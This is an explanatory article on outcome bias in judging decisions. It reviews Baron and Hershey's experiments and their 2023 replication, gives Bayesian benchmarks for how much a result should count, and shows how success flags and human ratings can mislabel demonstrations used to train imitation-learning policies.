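# Outcome bias in human judgments of decision quality and its effect on labeled demonstrations

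## Good decisions, good outcomes and labeled demonstrations

Outcome bias is the tendency to give a known result more weight in judging a decision than it deserves as evidence about that decision. Psychologists often illustrate it with a medical case. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition has chest pain that forced him out of a job he enjoyed and interferes with travel. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The story has two versions, which are the same until the operation. In one the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

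In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate the physician's decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and reminded them to evaluate the thinking behind it. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The physician's average ratings were 1.81 after the success and 0.45 after the death.

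Machine learning depends on similar judgments. Many systems learn by imitating recorded behavior that people or automatic checks have marked as good. If some recordings are marked good partly because of luck, the system learns to imitate those too.

### Decision, outcome and luck

Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information, the options and the stakes at the time. The outcome is what happened afterwards. Luck is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the information available at the time.

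The bypass case shows how the quality of a decision, its outcome and its label can differ. Without the operation, the man can expect ten more years, in pain. With it, he has a 92% chance of about fifteen years and an 8% chance of none, which averages 13.8. The operation is therefore the better bet on years alone. Someone who dreads an early death could still reasonably refuse it, and Baron and Hershey chose the 8% figure after pilot work because it made the decision look difficult. But whatever a rater thinks of the bet, it is the same in both versions of the case, and luck determined whether the patient survived.

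The odds of a good outcome depend on the decision. A physician who chooses an operation that kills 40% of patients, when a safer one would work as well, has decided badly, and more of those patients will die. Outcomes therefore reflect both decision quality and luck, and a single outcome doesn't show how much each contributed.

Arnauld and Nicole, philosophers and theologians associated with Port-Royal Abbey in France, complained about this confusion in *Logic or the Art of Thinking*, first published in 1662 and usually known as the Port-Royal Logic. They called it a weakness "often condemned but rarely avoided, to judge decisions by events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic* dates the book's last major revision in their lifetimes to 1683. They argued that people who see a failure look for the imprudence behind it and always find one, much as astrologers who already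 know of an event always find an aspect of the stars to explain it.

The last chapter of the same book shows how to judge a choice before its result is known, by weighing each possible good or harm together with its probability. Suppose ten players each stake one crown and one of them takes the pot. Each player can win nine crowns or lose one, and losing is nine times as likely as winning, so the game is fair, and the winner did not play any better than the other nine.

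This way of thinking became a profession in the twentieth century. Ronald Howard coined the phrase "decision analysis" for methods of engineering good decisions, according to a piece on his legacy from INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research. Decision analysts judge a decision by things anyone can check before the outcome is known, such as how the decision maker framed the problem, which alternatives they considered, how reliable the information was and whether the reasoning was sound.

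Decision analysts were already familiar with the distinction between the quality of a decision and its outcome. Baron and Hershey quote a 1974 textbook by Brown, Kahr and Peterson, who wrote that decision makers "cannot infallibly be graded by their results". The word "infallibly" leaves room for results to be evidence about a decision, though not proof. Baron and Hershey also quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who in 1984 described a decision as a bet, to be judged on the stakes and the odds, and called this "a very familiar elementary point". Baron and Hershey wanted to know how well people outside the profession observe the distinction.

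### What the decision maker knew and what the judge knows

Whether a rater has misused an outcome depends on what other information the rater had. Baron and Hershey sort information about the possible outcomes and their probabilities into three classes. *Actor information* is what only the decision maker knows when deciding, *judge information* is what only the evaluator knows when evaluating, and *joint information* is what both know. The actor and the judge can be the same person at different times. In the cases that matter here, the outcome is judge information, because the evaluator knows it and the decision maker did not.

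It is fair to use an outcome in judging a decision when the outcome is evidence of what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey discuss a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb, in which nurses read about poor performance by other nurses, such as leaving a bed railing down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others no harm followed. Nurses who read about bad results differed from the others in how probable they judged the result to have been and how responsible they held the nurse. This difference could be a bias, but it could also be a sensible inference, because a fall suggests that the patient was restless or not alert, and the nurse at the bedside might have seen this.

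So the fact that people take outcomes into account is weak evidence of outcome bias. To isolate the error, an experimenter has to give the judge everything relevant that the actor knew, and then add the outcome. In the bypass story, the raters know the patient's age and symptoms, the gain in life expectancy and the 8% risk, and they read in the instructions that the physician had no other information. The death then adds no evidence about the decision, so any drop in the rating is outcome bias.

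Raters may not believe what the experimenter tells them, and may suspect after a patient dies that the physician overlooked something. Baron and Hershey grant that this could happen in their own experiments, but they still count it as bias if the rater has no good reason for the disbelief.

### Two routes from an outcome to a rating

Hindsight bias is a different error, though the two often travel together. It consists in overestimating, once the result is known, how predictable that result was beforehand. It concerns a probability, whereas outcome bias concerns a grade. Baron and Hershey separate them with a diagram of two paths, which comes to this:

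```
outcome --> judged probability of the outcome --> rating of the decision
outcome ----------------------------------------> rating of the decision
```

Learning that the bypass patient died can lower a rater's judgment of the physician in two ways. The rater may come to feel that the operation was riskier than it had looked, and mark the physician down for taking a large risk. Or the rater may accept that the risk of death was 8% and mark the physician down anyway.

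The evidence for the first step of the upper path goes back to experiments from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how students read a short passage about an unfamiliar episode, such as the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible endings. Fischhoff told some students that one of the four had happened, whether or not it had, and told others nothing about the ending. Students who were told an ending gave it a probability 10.8 percentage points higher, on average, than students who were told none. Fischhoff named the effect "creeping determinism".

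The reported ending also changed which facts students found relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won found this detail highly relevant, while those who believed that the Gurkas had won found it much less so. A judge who reviews the evidence after learning the result therefore weighs it differently.

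FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of these experiments and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment of the 1975 paper, in which people had to answer as though they did not know the outcome. Seda and colleagues, who reported one of the failures in 2025, suggested that the original experiment replicates poorly. This is a reason not to rely on the 10.8 points as a measure of how strong hindsight bias is.

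Hindsight bias is not much of a reason to doubt outcome bias, because Baron and Hershey designed their cases to rule it out. Hindsight bias changes how likely a rater thinks the outcome was, so they stated the probabilities outright and looked for an effect that remained. They thought it likely that hindsight bias distorts ratings of decisions too, but noted that nobody had yet shown it, and they did not set out to. Outside the laboratory, both biases are usually possible at once, and the distortion can be larger than either would produce alone. Reminding a rater of the true odds may reduce hindsight bias, but it leaves outcome bias unchanged.

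### Demonstrations and the labels on them

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions for a learning system to imitate. Examples include a recording of a person steering a robot arm by remote control, a log of an expert's chess games, and a record of a doctor's treatment choices. The system learns a *policy*, which is a rule, usually a trained model, that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions.

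The simplest way to train a policy on demonstrations is *behavioral cloning*. The training procedure adjusts the model, over many passes through the recorded situations, until it assigns high probability to the action the demonstrator took in each one. The procedure does not evaluate whether those actions were good, so a model trained on clumsy demonstrations learns to be clumsy.

A *quality label* is any flag, score, ranking or confidence value that indicates how good a demonstration, or one step in it, is. The most basic kind is the *success flag*, which records whether the episode reached its goal. In *weighted imitation*, examples with better labels have more influence on the model during training. An example with a weight of 2 has the same effect as two copies of it in the data, and an example with a weight of 0 has no effect. *Filtering* is weighted imitation with only weights of 0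 and 1, so each recording is either kept or dropped.

In an invented example, ten recordings show people using a robot arm to lift a mug onto a shelf. In five of them the demonstrator grips the mug by the handle, which works 80% of the time, and in the other five by the rim, which works 40% of the time. The recordings happen to match those rates exactly.

| Grip | What happened | Recordings | Success flag |
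|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | Mug reached the shelf | 4 | Yes |
| Handle | Mug fell | 1 | No |
| Rim | Mug reached the shelf | 2 | Yes |
| Rim | Mug fell | 3 | No |

Suppose the trained policy reproduces the mix of grips in its data. Cloning all ten recordings gives a policy that uses the handle half the time and gets the mug onto the shelf 60% of the time. Filtering on the success flag leaves six recordings, four of them with the handle grip, and the resulting policy succeeds about 67% of the time. Someone who knows about mugs could instead rate each grip without considering the outcome. Using those ratings to count each handle recording three times as heavily as each rim recording gives 70% success, and keeping only the handle recordings gives 80%.

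Filtering on the success flag helped because good grips succeed more often than poor ones. But the flag was wrong about the quality of the grip in three cases out of ten. The filter discarded one sound demonstration because the mug slipped, and kept two poor ones that succeeded.

Rankings have the same problem. If we draw one new attempt with each grip and rank the pair by result, the results will differ 56% of the time, and the rim grip will rank higher in one out of seven of those pairs. Comparing success rates over hundreds of attempts with each grip would average out the luck, but a label on a single episode cannot, because the episode has only one result.

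The success flag may accurately record whether the mug reached the shelf, so it isn't biased in itself. The mistake is to treat it as a grade for the demonstrator's choices and give it more weight than one result justifies. Errors in a human score can be harder to see. A rater who watches the whole recording sees the mug fall before giving a score, and the outcome can then affect that score in either of the ways Baron and Hershey describe. The grip may now look shakier than it did a few seconds earlier, or the rater may dislike giving a high score to a recording that ends with a broken mug.

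Direct measurements of outcome bias in people who label demonstrations appear to be scarce. The laboratory results make it plausible but do not settle the question, because Baron and Hershey studied physicians' choices and monetary gambles and took care to leave no actor information, which is information only the decision-maker has. Recordings seldom capture everything the demonstrator knew. When a demonstrator grips a mug and it falls, the joint information is whatever the camera captured up to the moment of the grip, and the judge information is the rest of the video. The demonstrator may also have felt through the controls that the mug was starting to slide, which is actor information that no viewer can see. The fall can then be fair evidence of a loose grip that looked fine on screen, and a rater who lowers the score a little because of it has made no error. How far the score should drop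 depends on how much of the demonstrator's information is missing from the recording and how often a firm grip fails anyway.

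## How much an outcome should count in judging a decision

A rater who sees a mug fall learns something about whether the choice of grip was sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, gives how much the fall should change the rater's judgment. The calculation uses three numbers: how likely the rater thought it was that the decision was sound before learning the result, how often sound decisions lead to such a result, and how often poor ones do.

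### A benchmark from Bayes' rule

The probability that a decision was sound, given its result, equals P(sound) times P(result given sound), divided by P(result). The probability that it was poor has the same form and the same denominator. Dividing one by the other cancels P(result):

```
P(sound given result)     P(sound)     P(result given sound)
---------------------  =  --------  x  ---------------------
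P(poor given result)      P(poor)      P(result given poor)
```

The fraction on the left is the posterior odds, the odds once the rater knows the result. The next is the prior odds, and the last is the *likelihood ratio*. A likelihood ratio above 1 favors the view that the decision was sound, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose that, for some kind of decision, sound choices succeed 90% of the time and poor ones 70%. A rater who has studied one such choice but doesn't know its result thinks it equally likely to be sound or poor, so the prior odds that it is sound are 1. A success multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which raises the probability of soundness from 50% to 56%. A failure multiplies the prior odds by 0.1/0.3, or one third, which lowers the probability from 50% to 25%.

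The failure matters much more because most decisions of either kind succeed, so a success hardly separates them, whereas failures are three times as common among the poor ones. Out of 100 sound and 100 poor decisions, 160 succeed, of which 90 are sound, and 40 fail, of which 10 are sound. A success therefore raises the probability that a decision was sound from 50% to about 56%, while a failure lowers it to 25%. Across all 200 decisions, the rises and falls cancel out (160 × 6.25 points against 40 × 25 points), because otherwise the rater could have predicted the change and made it in advance. With long shots, a success matters more than a failure. If sound decisions succeed 30% of the time and poor ones 10%, a success raises the probability from 50% to 75%, while a failure lowers it only to 44%.

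The prior includes whatever the rater learns by examining the decision itself. In the first example, a rater who was 99% sure that the decision was sound should still be 97% sure after a failure.

Several outcomes give more evidence about decision quality than one does. If the same person makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, and luck is independent from one decision to the next, the likelihood ratios multiply. With the 90% and 70% success rates and even prior odds, ten results give the following.

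| Successes in ten | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the decisions were sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.3 | 93% |
| 9 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 8 | 0.83 | 45% |
| 7 | 0.22 | 18% |

It takes between four and five successes to offset one failure. The ratios for several outcomes can be multiplied together only if the outcomes are independent. If ten patients all did badly because of one contaminated batch of a drug, their physician had bad luck once, and multiplying ten ratios would count it ten times.

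Outcome bias is the weight a rater gives the result beyond this benchmark. If a rater goes from 50% to 10% after a failure, the evidence justifies 25 of those 40 percentage points, and the other 15 are bias. A rater who ignores the failure and stays at 50% is also wrong, by 25 points in the other direction.

Raters can also give an outcome too much weight while doing the arithmetic correctly, if they start from the wrong success rates. Someone who believes that sound decisions succeed 99% of the time and poor ones only 50% will conclude from one failure that the decision had a 2% chance of being sound. In *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, Hong and Henrich (2026) report experiments in which people made roughly this mistake, attributing success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance.

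### When the rater knows what the decision maker knew

For a rater who knows everything the decision maker knew, including the odds, the outcome should count for nothing. In the bypass case, a rater might be unable to decide whether the operation was the right choice, because that depends on how much weight to give an early death. Whether the choice was right or wrong, 8% of patients like this one die, so the likelihood ratio is 0.08/0.08, or 1, and the death leaves the rater exactly as undecided as before. Baron and Hershey also argue that an outcome carries no information about the decision maker's utilities, meaning how much that person values each possible result.

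Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared football shots that hit the goal post and went in with shots from similar places that hit the post and stayed out. UTS (2019), the university where Page worked, reported that the two groups of players did not differ significantly in average performance. A goal off the post is therefore almost no evidence of how well someone plays, and any credit a rater gives for it is nearly all bias.

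Some philosophers deny that an outcome should count for nothing once the judge has full information. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, gives two reasons why learning that something happened should often make people think it was more predictable. The first is the familiar point about hidden information. The second applies even to a judge who has all the evidence that was available beforehand, because a person can have the evidence and still be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines someone running a statistical analysis of a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten how to write one of the formulas. One version gives exposed people a 0.999 probability of cancer, the other 0.001, and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right. On hearing that an exposed person did get cancer, the analyst should think the first version is almost certainly right, though the data have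 not changed.

Bronfman reaches a similar conclusion about predictions in *Rationality in Hindsight*. In one example, a fan weighs the evidence about which team a basketball star will join and thinks it favors Cleveland, but the star announces Miami. The claim "it was rational to expect Cleveland" makes Cleveland more probable, as a trusted expert's opinion would. A claim that makes an event more probable loses support when the event doesn't happen. The fan therefore has some evidence of having misread the situation, even if the fan is certain what the evidence was.

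This argument is correct, but it doesn't change the benchmark, because a rater's doubt about their own analysis belongs in the prior. Suppose a rater has all the facts and is 95% sure they implied a 10% risk of failure, which would make the decision sound, but sees a 5% chance that they implied a 30% risk, which would make it poor. After a failure, the rater should be 86% sure that the decision was sound. So a rater with the full record of a complicated decision may fairly give the result some weight, and more weight when the record is harder to interpret. The bypass story leaves very little to interpret, since the text states the risk as a number. Hedden also calls the defense partial, and accepts that people can shift their judgments further than the evidence warrants, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

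### The case for judging by results

Raters outside the laboratory seldom know what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey think that a rater with no other information can reasonably presume that a disaster such as a space shuttle accident followed from bad decisions. An article in The Conversation makes the same case for skill and effort, because observers often can't know every choice a person could have made and usually can't know whether the person could have tried harder.

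The case for counting outcomes is stronger when decision makers may deceive their evaluators. People who expect an evaluation have a motive to misrepresent what they knew, and they can easily write a good rationale afterwards. If 95% of sound decisions and 90% of poor ones come with a convincing explanation, the explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 and is almost no help in telling them apart. The outcome is harder to fake, so a failure keeps its likelihood ratio of one third.

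A rater can also learn something from a result that matters for the next decision but not for the quality of the last one. Someone who bets on black and loses when drawing from an unfamiliar deck learns something about how many cards are red, and so has a reason to bet differently next time. The first bet was still reasonable if nobody could have known the mix of cards beforehand.

The economic argument for judging by results is that when an employer can't see how hard someone works, paying for results gives that person a reason to work. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Holmström (2016) describes which results pay should depend on. He uses the *informativeness principle*, which he and Shavell each published in 1979: an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the worker did beyond what the existing signals carry. One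 of his slides for the lecture reads "Information that is not informative should be excluded".

Holmström illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. A householder can take precautions that make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much damage burglars do once inside. Under the best policy, the householder pays a fixed amount after a break-in and the insurer covers the rest, however large, because the break-in is evidence about the precautions and the size of the loss is luck. Likewise, a rater who has seen a decision in full should use the result only if it adds information to what the rater saw.

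A better result can be evidence of worse work. Suppose output is effort plus luck, where effort is 0 or 1 and luck adds 0 or 6. An idle worker produces 0 or 6, and a diligent one produces 1 or 7. An output of 6 is better for the employer than an output of 1, but only an idle worker can produce it. Holmström makes this point with overlapping probability curves and concludes that pay should rise with the likelihood ratio, which need not rise with output.

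Holmström's model gives a reason to tie pay to outcomes, but it doesn't support grading decisions by them, even though its formula for the best contract contains the same likelihood ratio as the benchmark above. In the model, the employer already knows that the worker will choose high effort, because the contract makes it worthwhile. Holmström remarks that there is "nothing to infer" when the result arrives. A bad result lowers the worker's pay because the threat of that loss motivates the effort, but it doesn't change the employer's opinion of the worker. A company may have good reasons of this kind to pay people per successful demonstration, but they don't make the success flag a better grade for the actions in the recording.

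The incentive argument also depends on the work being hidden, because an employer who can see the effort can base pay on it directly. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, ran an experiment with visible effort. One player, the principal, could win $6 on the roll of a six-sided die and started with one winning number. A second player, the agent, could buy the principal up to four more numbers at 50 cents each. The principal saw how many the agent had bought and could then pay to reduce the agent's earnings. When principals also saw the roll before deciding, they punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. When they didn't see it, their punishments were twice as responsive to effort, so punishing by results weakened agents' incentive to buy numbers.

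It can also reward the wrong choice. Imagine a wheel with four equal segments and two lotteries that pay according to where it stops.

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $4 | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| Lottery B | $0 | $2 | $3 | $4 |

Lottery A pays $1, $2, $3 or $4 with equal chances, and lottery B pays $0, $2, $3 or $4 with equal chances. A is better because its lowest payoff is higher and the rest are the same. But if a single spin decides both payoffs, B can pay $2, $3, $4 and $0 when A pays $1, $2, $3 and $4, so B pays more on three spins out of four. An employer who gives a bonus whenever the chosen lottery beats the other one will then teach people to choose B. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, designed an experiment around lotteries of this type, in which the principal, who awards the bonus,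 sees both the choice and the results. Loewenfeld's model predicts that outcome bias can lead principals to reward the action they themselves like least.

When someone has to pick one of two candidates, however, even very weak evidence can decide the choice. If the candidates look identical except that one succeeded and the other failed, the successful one is the better choice. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) shows that the best selection processes favor early strong performers even when noise is much larger than the differences in ability. It can therefore be right to rank candidates by their results even when their scores should be nearly equal. The ranking becomes misleading when someone later treats it as a measure of how much better the winner was.

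### The dispute over calling it an error

In *Judgment by outcomes*, published four years after their own experiments, Hershey and Baron (1992) criticized the research on how people judge by results. According to Lipshitz's (1995) reply, also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they held that this research had not shown that judging by outcomes is a bias.

Lipshitz answered that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of *affirming the consequent*, the fallacy of arguing that poor decisions fail, this decision failed, and so this decision was poor. As a deduction, the argument is invalid because sound decisions fail too. His objection applies to a rater who ignores how often sound decisions fail, but not to the Bayesian version of the argument, which accounts for that rate and concludes only that the failure makes a poor decision more likely.

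Researchers can study judgment by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias, as Lipshitz also argued, and accounting researchers often use the neutral term "outcome effect". But anyone who wants to correct ratings has to decide how much of the effect to remove. In *The outcome effect*, a review of the accounting research, Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) call for work on how evaluators can use the relevant information in an outcome and ignore the rest.

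Researchers can measure whether people give an outcome the right weight by comparing their judgments with what Bayes' rule implies. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, did this for judgments of whether an auditor had been negligent, comparing how far people revised their opinions after a bad outcome with how far they should have, given their own prior beliefs. People gave the outcome too much weight when the Bayesian probability of negligence was relatively low and too little when it was relatively high, which Peecher and Piercey call reverse outcome bias. Telling people to disregard the outcome in those high-probability cases would have made their judgments worse.

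### Raters who answer a different question

Even where the benchmark is zero, a gap in ratings might not be an error, because the rater may have judged something other than the decision, most obviously blame. Many people and legislatures think blame should depend partly on results. Brownback and Kuhn note that in Oregon the minimum sentence is 25 years for murder and 10 for attempted aggravated murder, although only luck may separate the two crimes. Philosophers debate whether luck can affect what a person deserves, a problem they call *moral luck*. The answer matters for sentencing, but it doesn't change the benchmark, because two people who fire the same shot with the same aim and knowledge have made the same decision.

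Baron and Hershey therefore set aside earlier studies that had asked about responsibility or punishment. They point out that punishing worse results more severely can be a sensible general rule, since a worse result is a clue to negligence and a simple rule sets a clear precedent. Some of their participants seemed to have blame in mind. One defended using the outcome by saying that a patient's survivors "would not be satisfied by an explanation based on statistics alone".

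Competence is a harder case because a death in surgery is evidence about the surgeon's manual skill. Baron and Hershey dealt with this in one experiment by specifying that other staff carried out the operation. In recorded demonstrations, the person who chose the grip usually also performed it, so a dropped object may reflect a good choice of grip carried out clumsily. A rater who lowers the score for clumsiness is judging execution, which may be what the label is meant to measure.

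Raters may also doubt the odds they are given, and even a modest doubt could change their ratings considerably. Suppose that people reading the bypass story suspect, before they learn the ending, a one in six chance that the physician missed a warning sign. Suppose too that a missed sign raises the risk of death from 8% to 30%, and that missing one warrants a rating three points lower. The probability of a missed sign should then rise to 43% after a death and fall to 13% after a success. The average ratings would differ by about 0.9 points, the difference Baron and Hershey found. These numbers are invented, and the instructions gave raters little reason for so much suspicion, but the calculation shows that medical stories alone can't rule out this explanation.

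Researchers can avoid giving raters grounds for suspicion by using a task with known odds. Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, and dice work equally well. In Loewenfeld's pair of lotteries, one choice is also better regardless of the rater's attitude to risk. Some people may still misunderstand the odds. Brownback (2025), in *Outcome bias*, registered an experiment that presents the chance events in two ways to test whether the presentation affects punishment.

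Brownback and Kuhn used a further control to separate blame from belief. They showed uninvolved people one round of the dice game, including the agent's effort and the roll, and asked them to guess the agent's average effort over all 13 rounds. A guess within 0.1 of the true figure earned a dollar. The question didn't involve blame, and the roll didn't affect the guessers' winnings, so disappointment can't explain their answers either. Bad luck still lowered their guesses by as much as a drop of 0.25 standard deviations in observed effort would have. This is an error of belief, since the roll carries no information about the agent. The effect is much smaller than in the punishment task, where it was equivalent to a drop of 1.4 standard deviations and uninvolved punishers reacted to bad luck as strongly as the principals did. Blame could therefore have a large effect on how people punish,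 and a study that measures only punishment will probably overstate how much luck distorts their view of what someone did.

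## Experiments that change only the outcome

In five experiments published in 1988, Baron and Hershey asked people to judge a decision or a decision maker, not to choose a punishment. In each experiment, people judged more favorably when the result was good.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Scale | Average gap between good and bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
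| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 4.97 for surgery a physician chose, 4.15 for surgery the patient chose |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles | −30 to 30 | 9.91 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 25 of the same people | The physician's future competence | 0 to 100 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | Yes or no, at eight prices | Counts, given below |

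The scale from −30 to 30 is ten times as long as the first experiment's scale, so a gap of 4.97 on it corresponds to about 0.5 on the first.

### Surgery and diagnostic tests

The bypass case was one of 15 cases in the first experiment. All 20 participants rated every case, with matching cases placed as far apart in the list as possible, and half worked through the list in reverse order. When the patient instead of the physician decided on the bypass, the average rating was 1.00 after a success and 0.75 after a death. In similar cases about a liver operation, the physician's decision averaged 0.45 after a success and −0.30 after a failure, and the patient's averaged 1.05 and 0.35. The 0.70 figure is the average over all seven matched pairs.

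Participants rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of the pairs, rated the failed version higher in 9.3%, and gave both the same rating in 46.4%. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Two of the pairs had a correct answer. In these, a physician uses one of two tests to find out which of two equally likely diseases a patient has. Test 1 misidentifies 8% of patients with disease A and 20% of those with disease B, while test 2 misidentifies 14% and 2%. Treatment always cures A but cures B only a third of the time, so a mistake about A loses three times as many cures on average. Counting those mistakes three times gives 3 × 8 + 20 = 44 for test 1 and 3 × 14 + 2 = 44 for test 2. The tests are equally good, so the correct rating for choosing either is 0. The physician chose test 1. The average ratings were −0.07 and −0.22 when the patient's operation succeeded,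 and −1.30 and −1.35 when it failed. The ratings were close to correct after a success and much too low after a failure. Nobody rated these choices without an outcome, however, so it isn't clear that participants would have arrived at 0 without one.

The second experiment included a decision that most participants got wrong whatever the outcome. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false positive in 20% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 such women, 40 would get a correct positive result and 190 a false one, so even a positive result raises the chance of cancer to only 17%. The X-ray therefore can't change the treatment, and it has costs and dangers, so the physician shouldn't order it.

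| Decision | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician ordered the X-ray | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Physician did not order it | −1.0 | −9.3 |

The better outcome added 5.6 points in one row and 8.3 in the other, but ordering the useless X-ray added about 19. Hiding the outcome from these participants would have removed the smaller error but not the effect of the X-ray.

### Gambles and the option not taken

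The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one set of cases, a man can have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. He has to choose in advance, and he will learn how the gamble turned out even if he declines it.

| His choice | Result of the gamble | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | He would have won $300 | 9.3 |
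| The certain $200 | He would have won nothing | 15.1 |

The last two rows describe the same choice with the same payment, but participants rated it higher when the gamble the man had declined would have lost. Across all the gambles, the result of the option not taken had an average effect of 5.03 points, about half the effect of the result the person actually got. So participants seem to have considered both how much money the man got and how that compared with what he could have had.

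The gap of 9.91 for gambles is about twice the gap for surgery in the second experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants and stakes. But if people marked physicians down only because they suspected hidden mistakes, the gap should have shrunk or disappeared with a roulette wheel.

### Predictions about the next decision

A rater's opinion of one decision can affect how much they trust the person who made it with future decisions. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked participants to rate each physician's decision and predict the physician's future competence, from 0 for the least competent in the United States to 100 for the most. They told participants to imagine that patients would use these predictions to choose a doctor. Other staff carried out the procedures, so the physician's surgical skill could not affect the outcome.

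The analysis of each rating included only people who had said that the outcome should not affect it. They still predicted higher competence after a success, by 3.41 points on average, although their predictions were identical in 62% of the pairs. People whose ratings of decisions depended more on the outcome also tended to make competence predictions that depended more on it, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two effects.

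The fifth experiment separated good decisions from good results more sharply. The participants were 111 students in Baron's own course on thinking and decision making. Each imagined being paired with another student, who would choose gambles for both of them. Each gamble would pay both students $20 or nothing. Participants first said whether they would let this student make two further choices, at prices ranging from being paid $5 to paying $5. They then learned how the student's first two choices had turned out and answered again.

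Both choices were between two decks of cards, and drawing a red card won. The ordinary deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the mystery deck. In half of the versions, the student drew first from the mystery deck, put the card back, and then switched to the ordinary one. If every mix was equally likely at the start, a red first card raises the chance of drawing red from the mystery deck the next time to 67%, and a black one lowers it to 33%. The chance with the ordinary deck is always 50%. The switch was therefore sensible only if the student had lost the first draw.

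| Version | More willing to let the student choose | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

In the first two rows, participants became more confident in the student who had made the worse second choice and less confident in the one who had made the better choice. Only a few participants mentioned that one could learn from the mystery deck, which is a subtle point. But even participants who missed this had no reason to prefer the winner. Only one of the people who showed the bias gave the result as a reason. About 60% of all participants didn't change their answers.

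### The bypass case in larger samples

The first experiment had only 20 participants, so its estimate of the size of the effect is very uncertain. Aiyer and colleagues used only the heart operation and gave each of their 692 participants one of the four versions.

| Who decided | After success | After failure | Gap in 2023 | Gap in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
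| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

People rated physicians and patients about equally after a success, but rated physicians more harshly than patients after a failure. Ratings also varied more from person to person after a failure. The standard deviation for ratings of physicians was 0.84 after a success and 1.55 after a failure.

The larger gap may come from the change of design. Each person in Baron and Hershey's first experiment rated both versions of a case (a within-participants design), while each person in the 2023 study saw only one (a between-participants design). Someone who rates both versions may remember the first rating and repeat it, which gives a gap of zero. Without the tied pairs, the average gap in 1988 was 0.70/0.536, or about 1.3 points, close to the gap for physicians in 2023. But some of the ties must have been sincere rather than caused by memory, so memory probably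 explains only part of the difference. People who see both versions can also notice that only the ending has changed and correct for it if they think it shouldn't matter.

Seeing both versions could also increase outcome bias by suggesting to participants that the outcome is supposed to matter. Baron and Hershey raised this possibility and used a between-participants design in their fifth experiment partly to avoid it. Aiyer and colleagues point out that research on some other biases has found larger effects when each person sees both versions.

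The two studies also differed in other ways. The 2023 participants were online workers instead of students, and their failure version ended with "The operation failed", without mentioning a death. Before rating the decision, they had to answer questions about the story correctly, including whether the operation had succeeded, which could have drawn their attention to the outcome. *Reply to 2nd R&R decision letter review*, the team's published answer to the journal's editor, reports that removing or reordering such questions made no difference in several of the team's other replications. In the same reply, the team advised against comparing standardized effect sizes between the two designs, since researchers calculate them differently, and confirmed that the 1988 gap for the patient's heart operation was not statistically significant on its own. The gaps in points are easier to compare because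 both studies used the same scale, but they don't show how much of the increase came from the design.

A between-participants design is closer to ordinary rating work, where a rater usually sees a decision with the one ending it had.

### People who reject the use of outcomes

Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account when evaluating the decision, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely yes". The 44 people who answered 1 or 2 still gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 on average) than after a failure (0.96). Their gap of 0.75 was smaller than the 1.1 gap in the whole sample, but the group is too small to tell whether believing that outcomes shouldn't count reduced their bias.

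The other 94% chose 3 or higher. By contrast, when Baron and Hershey asked eight participants in their first 1988 experiment, seven said that outcomes should not count and the eighth was unsure. The online participants may have wanted to justify the rating they had just given, or they may have thought that results matter. Either way, the 2023 gap is an error by the standard of decision quality, but most of them didn't say they accepted that standard, so the gap as a whole doesn't show people failing by their own standards.

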